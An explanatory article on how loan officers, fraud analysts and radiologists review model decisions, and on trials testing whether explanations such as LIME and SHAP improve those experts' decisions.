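# Expert review of AI decisions in credit, fraud and radiology: what it catches and what it misses

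## How experts review model decisions in lending, fraud and radiology

Banks, online merchants and hospitals use statistical models to judge whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether a card payment is fraudulent, or whether a breast X-ray shows cancer. In many cases, a trained person checks the model's output before anyone acts on it. This expert is a loan officer or underwriter in lending, a fraud analyst in payments, and a radiologist in hospitals. Organizations pay for this review because every model makes mistakes, and an experienced person might spot some of them.

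A model's advice is its output about a case, which may be a score, a probability, a label or a recommended action. An override is an expert's decision to depart from that advice. Many systems add an explanation intended to show why the model gave its advice, such as a list of factors or a heatmap over a scan. Researchers disagree about whether explanations help experts catch bad advice or mostly make it more persuasive. Much depends on the details of the work, especially which cases reach the expert and whether anyone later finds out who was right.

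### A loan application

A lender's model can turn a credit card application and the applicant's credit record into a score, where a higher score means a lower risk of default. Banks use this score in different ways, according to *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. Some banks decide by the score alone, while small banks with few applications tend to treat it as one input among many. Most large retail lenders automatically approve applicants with high scores, reject those with low scores, and send borderline cases to an underwriter, which is known as a "gray zone" strategy.

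A 2026 OCC handbook on loan portfolios sorts the results of automated processing into auto-approve, auto-decline, recommended approve and recommended decline. Staff generally see only the two "recommended" outcomes. Most decisions on unsecured loans are fully automatic, which managers prefer because it is cheaper. Loans secured by a house or car usually get some manual review because the lender has to consider what the collateral is worth.

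An underwriter makes a low-side override by approving an applicant who scored below the cutoff, and a high-side override by refusing one who scored above it. In the credit card handbook's example, underwriters approved 60 of the 410 applicants who scored between 625 and 649, and refused 50 of the 450 who scored between 650 and 674. Underwriters record a reason for each override, and the bank tracks how the loans perform by reason, score band and the person who approved them.

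According to the OCC, overrides can show that a model leaves out something important. But loans approved below the cutoff often perform worse than loans above it, and a large number of overrides may conceal illegal discrimination. The handbook suggests comparing low-side overrides, which are approvals of applicants who scored below the cutoff, with applicants who only just passed. If underwriters choose well, the applicants they approve from just below the cutoff should repay better than those just above it. Reviewing overrides doesn't work if the recorded reasons are uninformative, which is why the OCC's *Fair Lending* handbook treats frequent use of "other" or "miscellaneous" as a warning sign.

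Some lenders give officers far more discretion. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. Its officers made every decision from 2016 to 2020. A model then decided alone until mid-2023, when the company brought the officers back, partly to reach new clients for whom the data were less informative. The model now recommends approval or rejection, an amount, an interest rate and a term, and the officer can change any of these.

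Loan officers change the model's recommendations substantially. Across 18,490 loans approved in 2024, the average amount rose from about 127,000 yuan in the model's recommendation to 162,000 in the officer's decision, while the average interest rate fell from 18.15% to 14.51% and the average term grew from under 17 months to almost 25. Officers also leave comments, such as one noting that a food processor's son was willing to share the interest payments. Lenders call knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record as data "soft information". The company's model uses some 20,000 variables, but the son's offer is probably not one of them.

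### A card payment

Fraud review is faster and narrower. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues describe the process at a large online merchant, using 231,362 payments from autumn 2019. The merchant's model, a random forest that combines the outputs of many decision trees, gave each payment a risk score from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approved payments below 500 (82.1% of all payments) and declined those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts reviewed the payments in between. Merchant-specific rules also sent them some payments from outside that range, which made up 6.2% of the data.

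For each payment, the analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the type of device and browser, the rough location of the internet connection, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the payment, decline it, or escalate it to a more senior colleague, who may do further research or contact the customer. Escalation is much more likely to end in the right answer, but it takes longer. The same merchant later hosted trials of explanations with its own analysts.

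The score bands limit which fraud analysts can catch. If a fraudulent payment scores 430 and no special rule picks it out, no analyst will look at it. The bands also make the analysts' job harder than you would expect from the model's overall accuracy, because analysts get the payments on which the score is least decisive. Within a band as narrow as 500 to 617, a somewhat higher score is probably little help to them.

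### A mammogram

Breast screening had a system of checks before AI arrived. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two readers assess every mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. In Britain the two readers assess each scan separately, according to Imperial College London, though the second may know what the first decided. The second reading is a weaker check when that happens.

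When the readers disagree, either a further reader or a panel decides whether to recall the woman for more tests (arbitration), or radiologists discuss the scan together (a consensus conference). *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes Germany's programme, which uses two independent radiologists, with a conference or arbitration where necessary. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% for the German programme between 2011 and 2016, so it missed roughly three in ten cancers, which were found another way.

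A model can enter this process at several points. Before the reading, it can sort scans by risk. In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), each scan with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist, and each high-scoring scan went to two. During the reading, software can mark the image. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, shows a typical display with the tumour outlined on the mammogram and a suspicion score beside it. MASAI also gave its radiologists this kind of support.

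Radiologists can also see the model's results after they have read the scan. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the model acted as an independent third reader, and the two radiologists read the scans without knowing its results. A scan with a high enough score went to the consensus conference even if both radiologists had passed it. The experts therefore saw the model's advice only after committing to an opinion, unlike radiologists who read a scan with the suspicious spot already circled.

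A large British trial is now comparing two of these arrangements. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, according to Zhang's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). The trial's entry in the public ISRCTN registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, lists three groups: AI in place of the second reader, AI for triage, and ordinary double reading. In one AI group, the software analyses the scan after the expert, to find cancers the expert may have missed, and in the other it analyses the scan before the expert does (University of Warwick, *EDITH Participant Information Sheet*, 2026). At least one radiologist still reads every scan. The trial assigns whole clinic days, covering 660,000 women, to one group or another, according to ISRCTN.

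### Four forms of review

"Human review" covers at least four different jobs, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

In the most familiar arrangement, the expert is responsible for the decision from the start and uses the model's output as one piece of evidence among several. An underwriter at a small bank works this way when weighing a credit score alongside everything else in the file, as does a radiologist reading a mammogram marked by a model.

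Approving a proposed decision looks similar but has a different default. The officer in Zhejiang opens a file that already contains a decision, including the amount and interest rate, which stands unless the officer changes it. Disagreeing takes effort and often a written reason. One would expect this to encourage automation bias, the habit of giving a model's advice more weight than it deserves. But the size of the changes in Zhejiang suggests that officers do not always defer to the default, at least when they have their own targets to meet and their own view of the client.

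An audit examines a sample of decisions after they have been made. In one OCC procedure, examiners take 50 denied applicants from a group that the law protects against discrimination, all with scores marginally below the cutoff, and 50 approved applicants from a comparison group, with scores marginally above it. They then check whether staff described the two groups' qualifications in the same way and gave them the same help with their applications. No single file would reveal such unequal treatment. But the audit comes too late for the people in the sample unless the bank reopens their cases.

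The experts' remaining job is to judge the model's explanations across many cases, to find out whether it relies on sensible features. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, recommend that radiologists do this routinely. They cite some models for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays that turned out to rely on the chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. A heatmap centred on the drain looks like an oddity in one patient, but the same pattern in two hundred means the model will probably fail on untreated patients, the people it is meant for. The proper response is to retrain or withdraw the model, because overriding it on a single case would not help much.

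### Errors, and when anyone finds out

A case is positive when the condition being looked for is present, such as a borrower who will default, a payment that is fraudulent or a woman who has cancer. A false positive is a negative case judged to be positive, and a false negative is a positive case judged to be negative. Counting either kind of error requires a reference standard, which is the answer used to score the decision.

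| | Loan application | Card payment | Screening mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | Lender refuses someone who would have repaid | Merchant blocks a genuine customer | Clinic recalls a woman without cancer |
| False negative | Lender approves someone who defaults | Merchant ships goods to a fraudster | Readers pass a scan that shows cancer |
| Reference standard | Repayment record | Chargeback or confirmed fraud report | Biopsy, or follow-up over years |
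| Usual wait | Months, up to about three years | Weeks | Weeks after a recall; years or never after a pass |
| Error that tends to stay hidden | False positive | False positive | False negative |

The two errors rarely cost the same. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the costs for the merchant after analysing its data and consulting the analysts. They estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs the merchant about $300, including the refund, the lost goods, card-processor charges and the encouragement to other fraudsters. Declining a genuine $100 payment costs about $80, because half of those customers will find another way to pay and only one in ten will leave for good. An analyst can therefore make more errors in total and still lose the merchant less money.

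The base rate, the share of cases that are positive, matters at least as much. Call it b. If a reviewer catches a share s of the positive cases and wrongly flags a share f of the negative ones, then the fraction of flags that are correct is

b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

The share of a reviewer's flags that are correct depends partly on how common positive cases are, even when the reviewer's skill stays the same. For example, a reviewer might catch 80% of positive cases and wrongly flag 1.5% of negative ones. About 15% of the payments that the merchant's analysts review are fraudulent, so out of 1,000 such payments this reviewer would flag 120 fraudulent ones and about 13 genuine ones, and 90% of the flags would be correct. If the same reviewer read 1,000 mammograms, eight of which showed cancer, there would be about 6 correct flags and 15 false alarms, and only 30% of the flags would be correct.

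Those mammogram figures are close to the interim results of the MASAI trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, with a false-positive rate of 1.5%. A radiologist who learns from experience that most alarms are false is therefore right, but may still dismiss an alarm that points to a real cancer.

How quickly experts could learn from their mistakes depends on how soon they find out the outcome. Many credit models predict borrowers' behaviour over 24 to 36 months, though the OCC notes that banks look for early signs of trouble from three months. Chen and colleagues had to drop 6,791 of the 28,198 loans in their data because some repayments were not yet due. Card fraud is usually discovered within weeks, when the real cardholder notices the charge and the bank reverses it (a chargeback).

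Lenders and payment companies can use repayments and chargebacks to check only the loans and payments they approved. A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, and a blocked payment cannot produce a chargeback. A lender could therefore spend years turning away applicants who would have repaid, and its default figures would not show the mistake.

In screening, by contrast, the gap is in the cases that readers clear. When the clinic recalls a woman, she has further imaging and perhaps a biopsy, which show fairly soon whether she has cancer. If the readers miss a cancer in a woman they clear, it may surface as an interval cancer, one that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or at her next appointment, which in Britain comes three years later, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. It may also never surface, since some cancers grow so slowly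 that they cause no symptoms in the woman's lifetime. By the time a missed cancer appears, the radiologist has read many thousands of other scans and is unlikely to remember this one.

### What an explanation contains

Explanations come in several types, all of which describe something about the model. Experts can easily read too much into them by treating them as information about the borrower, payment or patient they want to know about.

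Feature attribution gives each input a share of the model's score. If a payment scores 560 and the average payment scores 480, the display might add 90 points for a shipping address that differs from the billing address and 40 for an unfamiliar device, and subtract 50 because the account is five years old. The merchant's analysts saw a display like this in the trials. It showed the six most influential features, in red if they pushed the score towards fraud and green if they pushed it away.

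Two methods, LIME and SHAP, produce most such lists. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to those changes. SHAP calculates how much each feature shifts the output across different combinations of the other features, then averages those shifts. In the example, the 90 points describe how the model calculated its score and do not show that the address is suspicious. An analyst who sees gift wrapping in the order has a reason to discount the points, since the customer may be sending a present, but that reason is not on the list.

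A saliency map does a similar job for images. On a chest X-ray that a model has labelled "collapsed lung", a warm-coloured patch marks the region that most influenced the label. One common method, Grad-CAM, estimates this region by working backwards from the label through the network's last image-processing layers. The map shows the region's approximate location, but not what the model detected there or whether the lung has collapsed.

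A heatmap sometimes fails to show even where the model looked. Durak and colleagues describe an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the learned parameters of image models step by step. Several popular methods kept producing much the same heatmaps, which followed edges and textures in the picture and depended little on what the model had learned. In a separate test on mammograms, the hottest point of the map fell inside the lesion experts had outlined only 30% to 41% of the time, depending on the method.

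The literature therefore distinguishes plausible explanations, which match what an expert would expect, from faithful ones, which reflect the computation that produced the advice. Experts can judge only plausibility by looking, because a heatmap that sits on the tumour looks the same whether or not it is faithful. An implausible explanation can also be faithful, as with the chest drains, and it is then more useful than a plausible but unfaithful one.

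Similar-case explanations show past examples instead of factors. An underwriter considering a bakery's application might see the five earlier borrowers that the model rates as most similar, four of whom repaid. This shows what the model treats as similar, but it does not mean that the bakery has an 80% chance of repaying. Five cases are very few, the model's measure of similarity may leave out something obvious to a baker, and the examples can include only borrowers the lender approved. A counterfactual explanation, a related type, gives the smallest change that would have altered the model's advice, such as an existing debt 20,000 yuan lower. This shows where the model's threshold lies, but a borrower who pays off that amount may be no more reliable than before.

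Written rationales are the newest type, and the most like a colleague's opinion. A model that handles both images and text might label a mammogram suspicious and generate text describing an irregular 9 mm mass with spiky edges in the upper outer part of the left breast. Unlike a heatmap, this text contains claims about the patient that a radiologist can check against the scan. If there is no such mass, the rationale is wrong and the advice needs closer scrutiny. If the mass is there, the radiologist has learned something about the breast but little about how the model reached its conclusion, because the text may be a plausible explanation generated to fit that conclusion. Durak and colleagues want factual accuracy and faithfulness to the model's reasoning tested separately, since a rationale can pass one test and fail the other.

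## How trials compare decisions with and without explanations

A faithful explanation may not change a decision. An analyst may read an accurate list of the factors behind a fraud score and then decline a payment they would have declined anyway. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have experts decide past cases with and without explanations, then compare their errors against the known outcomes. Seemingly minor details of the trial design can change the result. Two trials with the same three fraud analysts differed on whether even the model's score made their decisions more accurate.

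### The arms of a trial

A full trial compares four groups of decisions, or arms. In the data-only arm, the expert sees only the case data. In the advice-only arm, the expert also sees the model's score or recommendation. The explanation arm adds an explanation of that advice. The placebo arm replaces the explanation with one that looks real but has random or irrelevant content.

Trials measure the effect of an explanation by comparing decisions made with the AI's advice and an explanation to decisions made with the advice alone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines an explanation's behavioural value as average accuracy with the explanation minus average accuracy without it. It also recommends a pilot without explanations, so that researchers can choose explanations that supply what people are missing.

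Some trials leave out the advice-only arm, so any effect of the advice is attributed to the explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. They did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. But none of them saw the model's prediction without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of the improvement, if any, came from the explanations.

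In the fraud study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts judged 76.6% of payments correctly with the data alone, 82.2% with the model's score added, and 83.2% with the score and a LIME explanation. Without the group that saw the score but no explanation, the study would have shown a gain of 6.6 percentage points for "explainable AI". The score accounts for 5.6 of those points, and chance could easily explain the remaining one.

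Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found the same gap across 33 studies of people making yes-or-no decisions. People with AI advice and explanations outperformed people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people with advice alone by only 0.09. If accuracy typically varied by 10 points from person to person, 0.09 would be a gain of less than one point. Even that may overstate the benefit, because the gain was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias but 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in those with the lowest.

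The placebo arm shows experts random explanations to test whether an explanation's content matters. An explanation might help just because it makes the expert slow down and look again, or do harm because an official-looking panel is reassuring. If random explanations work as well as real ones, the content isn't responsible for the benefit.

Amarasinghe and colleagues used two kinds of placebo explanation. One listed features picked at random from those available to the model, which looked plausible because most of the model's features were sensible. The other listed true but useless facts, such as the last digit of the card number or the seconds in the payment's timestamp. In both kinds, the researchers showed each item in red or green at random. They mixed the two kinds so that analysts would not face a long run of obvious nonsense and start treating the task differently.

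### Who decides which cases

Researchers can randomise by case, by expert or by order.

When a trial randomises by case, every expert works in every arm, and chance determines which cases go into each arm. This suits a workplace with few experts, because strict and lenient analysts both contribute to every arm. The drawback is that what experts learn in one arm carries over to the others. For example, an analyst who learns from the explanations that the model relies heavily on shipping addresses will still know this when reviewing cases without explanations.

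Randomising by expert avoids carry-over because each person stays in one arm throughout. But the arms contain different people, and if one arm happens to get better radiologists, its results will look better whether or not they see explanations. This is unlikely only when the trial has many experts.

In a crossover trial, each expert works both with and without explanations. A randomly chosen half start with explanations and the rest start without, so that practice and fatigue affect both conditions about equally. Experts can decide the same cases twice if a wash-out period, usually some weeks, gives them time to forget their first answers. A wash-out probably helps a radiologist forget a particular scan more than it removes a habit learned from the model. Haag excluded studies in which participants used several kinds of support in turn, because of this kind of learning. Some researchers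 vary two things at once, as in a radiology experiment that crossed AI advice with access to the patient's history.

### Right advice and wrong advice

Overall accuracy can conceal the result that matters most. Let a be the share of cases on which the model is right, R the share of those cases that experts also get right, and W the share of the model's errors that experts correct. Then

accuracy = a·R + (1 − a)·W

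Suppose the model is right in 90% of cases. Without explanations, experts follow its right advice 95% of the time and correct 40% of its errors, so their accuracy is 89.5%. With explanations, they follow its right advice 98% of the time but correct only 20% of its errors, and their accuracy is 90.2%. The trial would show a small improvement in accuracy, even though the experts catch half as many of the model's mistakes.

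Trials should report R and W separately, because a hospital that employs radiologists specifically to catch those mistakes would want to know this. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a comparison in which written explanations made people judging ideas more likely to follow a language model's recommendations to reject them, some of which were wrong.

### How many decisions a trial needs

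Small improvements take a lot of decisions to detect. Suppose that experts are right 85% of the time with advice alone, and researchers want to find out whether explanations raise this to 90%. They usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (the trial's power) of detecting a real one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates, the number of decisions in each arm is about

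n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 7.85 follows from the choice of 5% and 80%. The two terms in the brackets are 0.1275 and 0.09, and the squared difference is 0.0025, so each arm needs about 680 decisions.

This formula treats every decision as independent. When researchers randomise by expert, 100 decisions by one analyst give less information than 100 decisions by 100 analysts, because decisions by the same analyst tend to be similar. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between experts. If each expert makes m decisions and the correlation is ρ, researchers have to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 decisions each and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 5.95, and each arm needs about 4,060 decisions from 41 experts. The fraud trials used all three analysts available for the merchant's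 reviews.

Reporting results separately for wrong advice leaves even fewer cases to compare. If a model is 90% accurate, 500 cases contain only about 50 errors. With 50 errors in each arm, a trial can reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 40% to 67% in the share of errors that experts correct. Researchers can add more wrong advice, but experts are then working with a less reliable model than the one they normally use, and they may notice.

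### The first fraud trial

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first trial with the online merchant whose score bands the previous section described. Three professional analysts who already used the system reviewed 1,300 payments, all from the band in which the merchant normally asks for human review. They saw 200 payments without the score, then 200 with it, and finally 300 with each of three types of explanation, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter works only on models made of decision trees, such as the merchant's random forest.

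Jesus and colleagues chose the payments so that half were fraudulent, a large change from the analysts' normal work. The analysts could also only approve or decline payments, not escalate them.

| Analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Genuine payments declined | Seconds per payment | Accuracy recalculated for 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 | 77.0% |
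| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 | 72.1% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 | 80.5% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 | 78.1% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 | 79.5% |

With no help from the model, the analysts were 62% accurate. Seeing the model's score made them faster but lowered their accuracy to 51%, about the same as tossing a coin. Adding explanations seemed to recover most of the loss, though accuracy stayed below 62%.

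The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. The gains over the score alone ranged from 5.5 to 8.7 points, and none was statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues had planned the sample to detect a difference of 15 points, so the trial was too small for effects of this size. (Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the increase in accuracy as statistically significant, but the 2021 tests against the score alone do not support that.)

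The ranking also depends on the artificial 50% fraud rate. The last column of the table shows how accurate the analysts would have been if they had caught fraud and declined genuine payments at the same rates, but only 15% of payments had been fraudulent, as in the merchant's real review queue. At that fraud rate, all three explanation arms would have been more accurate than the data-only arm.

The analysts would probably have behaved differently in practice too. They approved more than 70% of the payments in every arm although half were fraudulent, presumably because they expected about as much fraud as on a normal day. That makes it hard to know what their 51% accuracy with the score means for their job.

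Jesus and colleagues also found that the explanation methods often listed different features for the same payment. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of the features they listed, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5%. LIME used 34 of the 111 available features, and one of them appeared in about 90% of its explanations. An analyst learns little about a particular payment from a factor listed for nearly all of them, which may be why the analysts liked LIME least.

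### Putting a price on mistakes

In the second trial, Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the same merchant, model and three analysts, but used new payments and made the task more like the real job. They kept the natural fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate, added the two placebo arms, and used 500 payments in each of the seven arms.

They also replaced accuracy with a measure of money. Percent Dollar Regret (PDR) is the revenue a merchant loses through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what it would earn if every decision were right. Let D be the total value of genuine payments that analysts decline, F the value of fraudulent payments they approve, and G the value of all genuine payments. Then

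PDR = [(β + δλ)·D + α·F] / [(1 + λ)·G]

Here λ is the value of a customer's future purchases, as a multiple of the current purchase. Amarasinghe and colleagues set it at 3, because customers came back 2.3 times on average within a year and the merchant cares about purchases over several years. β is the chance of losing the current sale after declining a genuine payment (0.5), and δ is the chance of losing the customer for good (0.1). α is the cost of approving a fraudulent payment, which they set at three times the payment's value. They print α as −3, but the formula is only correct with a positive number.

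These values are the basis for the costs given earlier, $80 for declining a genuine $100 payment and $300 for approving a fraudulent one. They also make each dollar of genuine payments worth $4 in the long run. The five invented payments below show how this works for two analysts.

| Payment | Truth | Analyst A | Loss | Analyst B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Genuine | Approves | $0 | Approves | $0 |
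| $250 | Genuine | Approves | $0 | Approves | $0 |
| $50 | Genuine | Declines | $40 | Approves | $0 |
| $40 | Fraud | Approves | $120 | Declines | $0 |
| $200 | Fraud | Declines | $0 | Approves | $600 |

The genuine payments total $400, so the merchant could earn $1,600 from them in the long run. Analyst A is right about three of the five payments and loses $160, for a PDR of 10%. Analyst B is right about four of the five and loses $600, for a PDR of 37.5%. The merchant would much rather employ A, even though B is more accurate.

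Accuracy is an especially poor guide at the merchant's real fraud rate. Someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any arm. If fraudulent and genuine payments were about the same size, that person's PDR would be around 13%, which is worse than the analysts'.

The numbers behind PDR are partly guesses. The researchers could not tell from the merchant's data how often a declined customer gives up on a purchase, so they assumed that half do. Their conclusions held when they tried other values.

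### The second fraud trial

| Analysts saw | PDR | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Genuine payments declined | Escalated | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
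| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

This time, the score improved the analysts' accuracy by almost 6 points. It made little difference to PDR because the gain came almost entirely from declining fewer genuine payments, a mistake that costs less than missing fraud. The analysts caught about half of the fraud with or without the score.

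Compared with the score alone, explanations did not measurably improve PDR, accuracy or the share of payments that analysts escalated. Analysts took about 16 seconds longer per payment with SHAP and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter. They made similar decisions with placebo explanations and real ones.

LIME has the highest accuracy in the table and the highest PDR. With LIME, analysts wrongly declined 8% of genuine payments, against 12% with the score alone, but they caught less of the fraud, 38.7% against 49.3%. Genuine payments far outnumber fraudulent ones, so accuracy rose slightly even though estimated losses grew. The difference in PDR could be due to chance.

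Analysts caught less fraud in every explanation and placebo arm than with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the real explanations and the score alone, but the trial was too small to rule one out. At a 15% fraud rate, 500 payments include about 75 fraudulent ones, so the drop with LIME amounts to roughly eight more missed frauds. Detecting a real fall from 49% to 39% would take about 2,550 payments in each arm, about 380 of them fraudulent. The trial is reasonable evidence that these explanations didn't help much, but much weaker evidence that they did no harm.

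Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that the senior colleague always decides escalated payments correctly, and added ten minutes to the time for each one. At the escalation rates in the table, this penalty adds about 35 seconds to the data-only average and 13 seconds to the average with the score. Fewer escalations therefore account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved with the score. The analysts' own work on each payment took only about 6 seconds less.

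The analysts nevertheless felt better informed with explanations. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They could also tell good explanations from bad. When they saw placebos, they rated the available information worse than when they had no explanation, although they still had the data and score. Yet they did not escalate more payments, and their losses were about the same. Asking experts whether an explanation is useful is therefore a poor substitute for checking their decisions.

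In interviews after the trial, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted factors compared with past decisions. They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen to make relevant details easier to find. The explanations in the trial did neither and mostly gave the analysts more to read.

### What the second trial leaves open

The trial by Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts. When the researchers used a regression to adjust for differences between the analysts and for the size of each payment, the effects on decision time barely changed. One unusual analyst is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but we can't tell from three people how other analysts would behave, especially at other companies.

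The fixed order is probably the more serious problem. The analysts did the data-only arm first, then the arm with the score, and then the explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the placebos. The share of payments they approved rose from 71.7% to 80.8% and then to over 85%. The explanations may have made the analysts more lenient, or the analysts may have grown more lenient as the trial went on. Either would explain the lower fraud detection in the table. The researchers suspect that the order also affected decision times. SHAP slowed the analysts more than random explanations did, perhaps because by the end they had learned to ignore the panel.

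A crossover design, alternating short blocks with and without explanations, could have reduced this problem even with three analysts. The researchers instead ran the trial in stages, each adding one piece of information. Analysts had only a few hours a week for the trial, so they spent little time on each arm, and they didn't find out which decisions they had got wrong. They receive regular feedback in their normal job, so they might have learned to use the explanations eventually.

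It is also unclear which change made the second trial's results differ from the first's. The researchers changed the fraud rate, the sample size, the available decisions and the scoring all at once, and by then the analysts had seen hundreds of explanations. The fraud rate is a strong candidate because the recalculated accuracy figures depend heavily on it. But even after recalculation, the score lowers accuracy in the first trial and raises it in the second.

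Both trials tested a random forest that the merchant was using in 2019, with lists of factors as explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that explanations may be least clear in the review band, where the model's predictions are least certain. Other types of explanation might work better, and the same lists might work better in a job where experts review the highest scores.

### Simulated analysts

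Trials like these take analysts away from their work, so researchers can test only a few explanations. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, suggest first screening explanations with simulated users, which are machine learning models trained to predict the right answer from the same information the expert gets. If adding an explanation doesn't improve the simulated user's predictions, the explanation may contain little to help a person.

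Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this on the merchant's data in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*. They trained a separate random forest for each type of explanation on 1,000 payments and tested it on 500 others that the analysts had reviewed in the corresponding arm. For the version without explanations, they used a comparable set. The table gives the PDR for the simulated users and the real analysts. The real analysts' figure for the score alone differs slightly from the original 8.9%, possibly because of how the data were prepared.

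| Information | Simulated user | Real analysts | 90% interval for real analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and score | 9.7% | 9.2% | 6.8% to 11.2% |
| With SHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% | 7.8% to 11.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% | 8.1% to 11.9% |
| With LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% to 14.5% |

None of the explanations gave the simulated users a statistically clear advantage, which matches the result with people. Martin and colleagues take this as early support for the method. The support is modest, since both comparisons may simply have been too small to detect a difference. A better test would use an explanation that helps people and check whether it also helps simulated users.

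The simulated users were poor at predicting analysts' decisions on individual payments. Martin and colleagues measured how well the simulated users' output separated the payments that analysts declined from those they approved, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simulated users scored between 0.68 and 0.73. The merchant's original fraud score did about equally well, so simulating an analyst did not improve predictions of what real analysts would do.

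This is to be expected, because tests with simulated users measure how much useful information an explanation contains. Unlike analysts, simulated users don't get tired, skip the panel or become alarmed by a row of red bars. Explanations might make wrong advice more convincing through such human reactions, so an explanation could pass a test with simulated users and still mislead every analyst who reads it. Chen and Talwalkar report a similar result from a task in which people matched documents as a stand-in for assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods thought the highlights were helpful, but their decisions were worse than with the model's output alone.

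Martin and colleagues also say that simulated users cannot replace trials with people. Simulated users are probably most useful for answering preliminary questions at low cost. For instance, when the researchers removed the payment details and gave the simulated users only the score and the explanation, PDR hardly changed with TreeInterpreter but rose from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. A merchant considering a shorter screen to save analysts time would have a reason to drop LIME before paying for a trial.

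A language model could in principle take the analyst's place by reading a case and giving a decision with reasons. But it can give coherent reasons for a wrong decision, so anyone using one to choose between explanations would have to check its decisions as carefully as a person's.

### Trials since 2025

Recent studies of financial crime have turned to language models, but no trial among them appears to compare the decisions analysts make with advice alone to those they make with advice and a written rationale. The largest of these studies is a crossover trial at a bank in Georgia, reported in *AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Bagashvili, 2025). Fifty-two staff each did two tasks with a chatbot built on a large language model and two by hand. The tasks included reviewing a contract in Slovak and checking the background of someone who wanted to open an account. Half used the chatbot for the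 first and third tasks, and the other half used it for the second and fourth.

With the chatbot, average accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 78.3% by hand, and the average time fell from 28.5 minutes to 13.8. The reduction in time is too large to be chance. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because the analysis treated 104 pairs of results as independent although each person supplied two pairs. The trial also could not isolate the effect of an explanation, because it only compared having the chatbot with not having it. Much of the benefit may have come from translation and summaries.

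Other studies ask experts what they think of the explanations. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Analysts found its SHAP charts slow to interpret, so the developers added summaries written by a language model. A summary might describe a sudden rise in incoming money compared with the account's usual pattern. Analysts reported that the summaries helped them decide faster whether an alert deserved a closer look. They may well be right, but the evidence is their own feedback, and the study did not compare how many mules they caught with and without the summaries.

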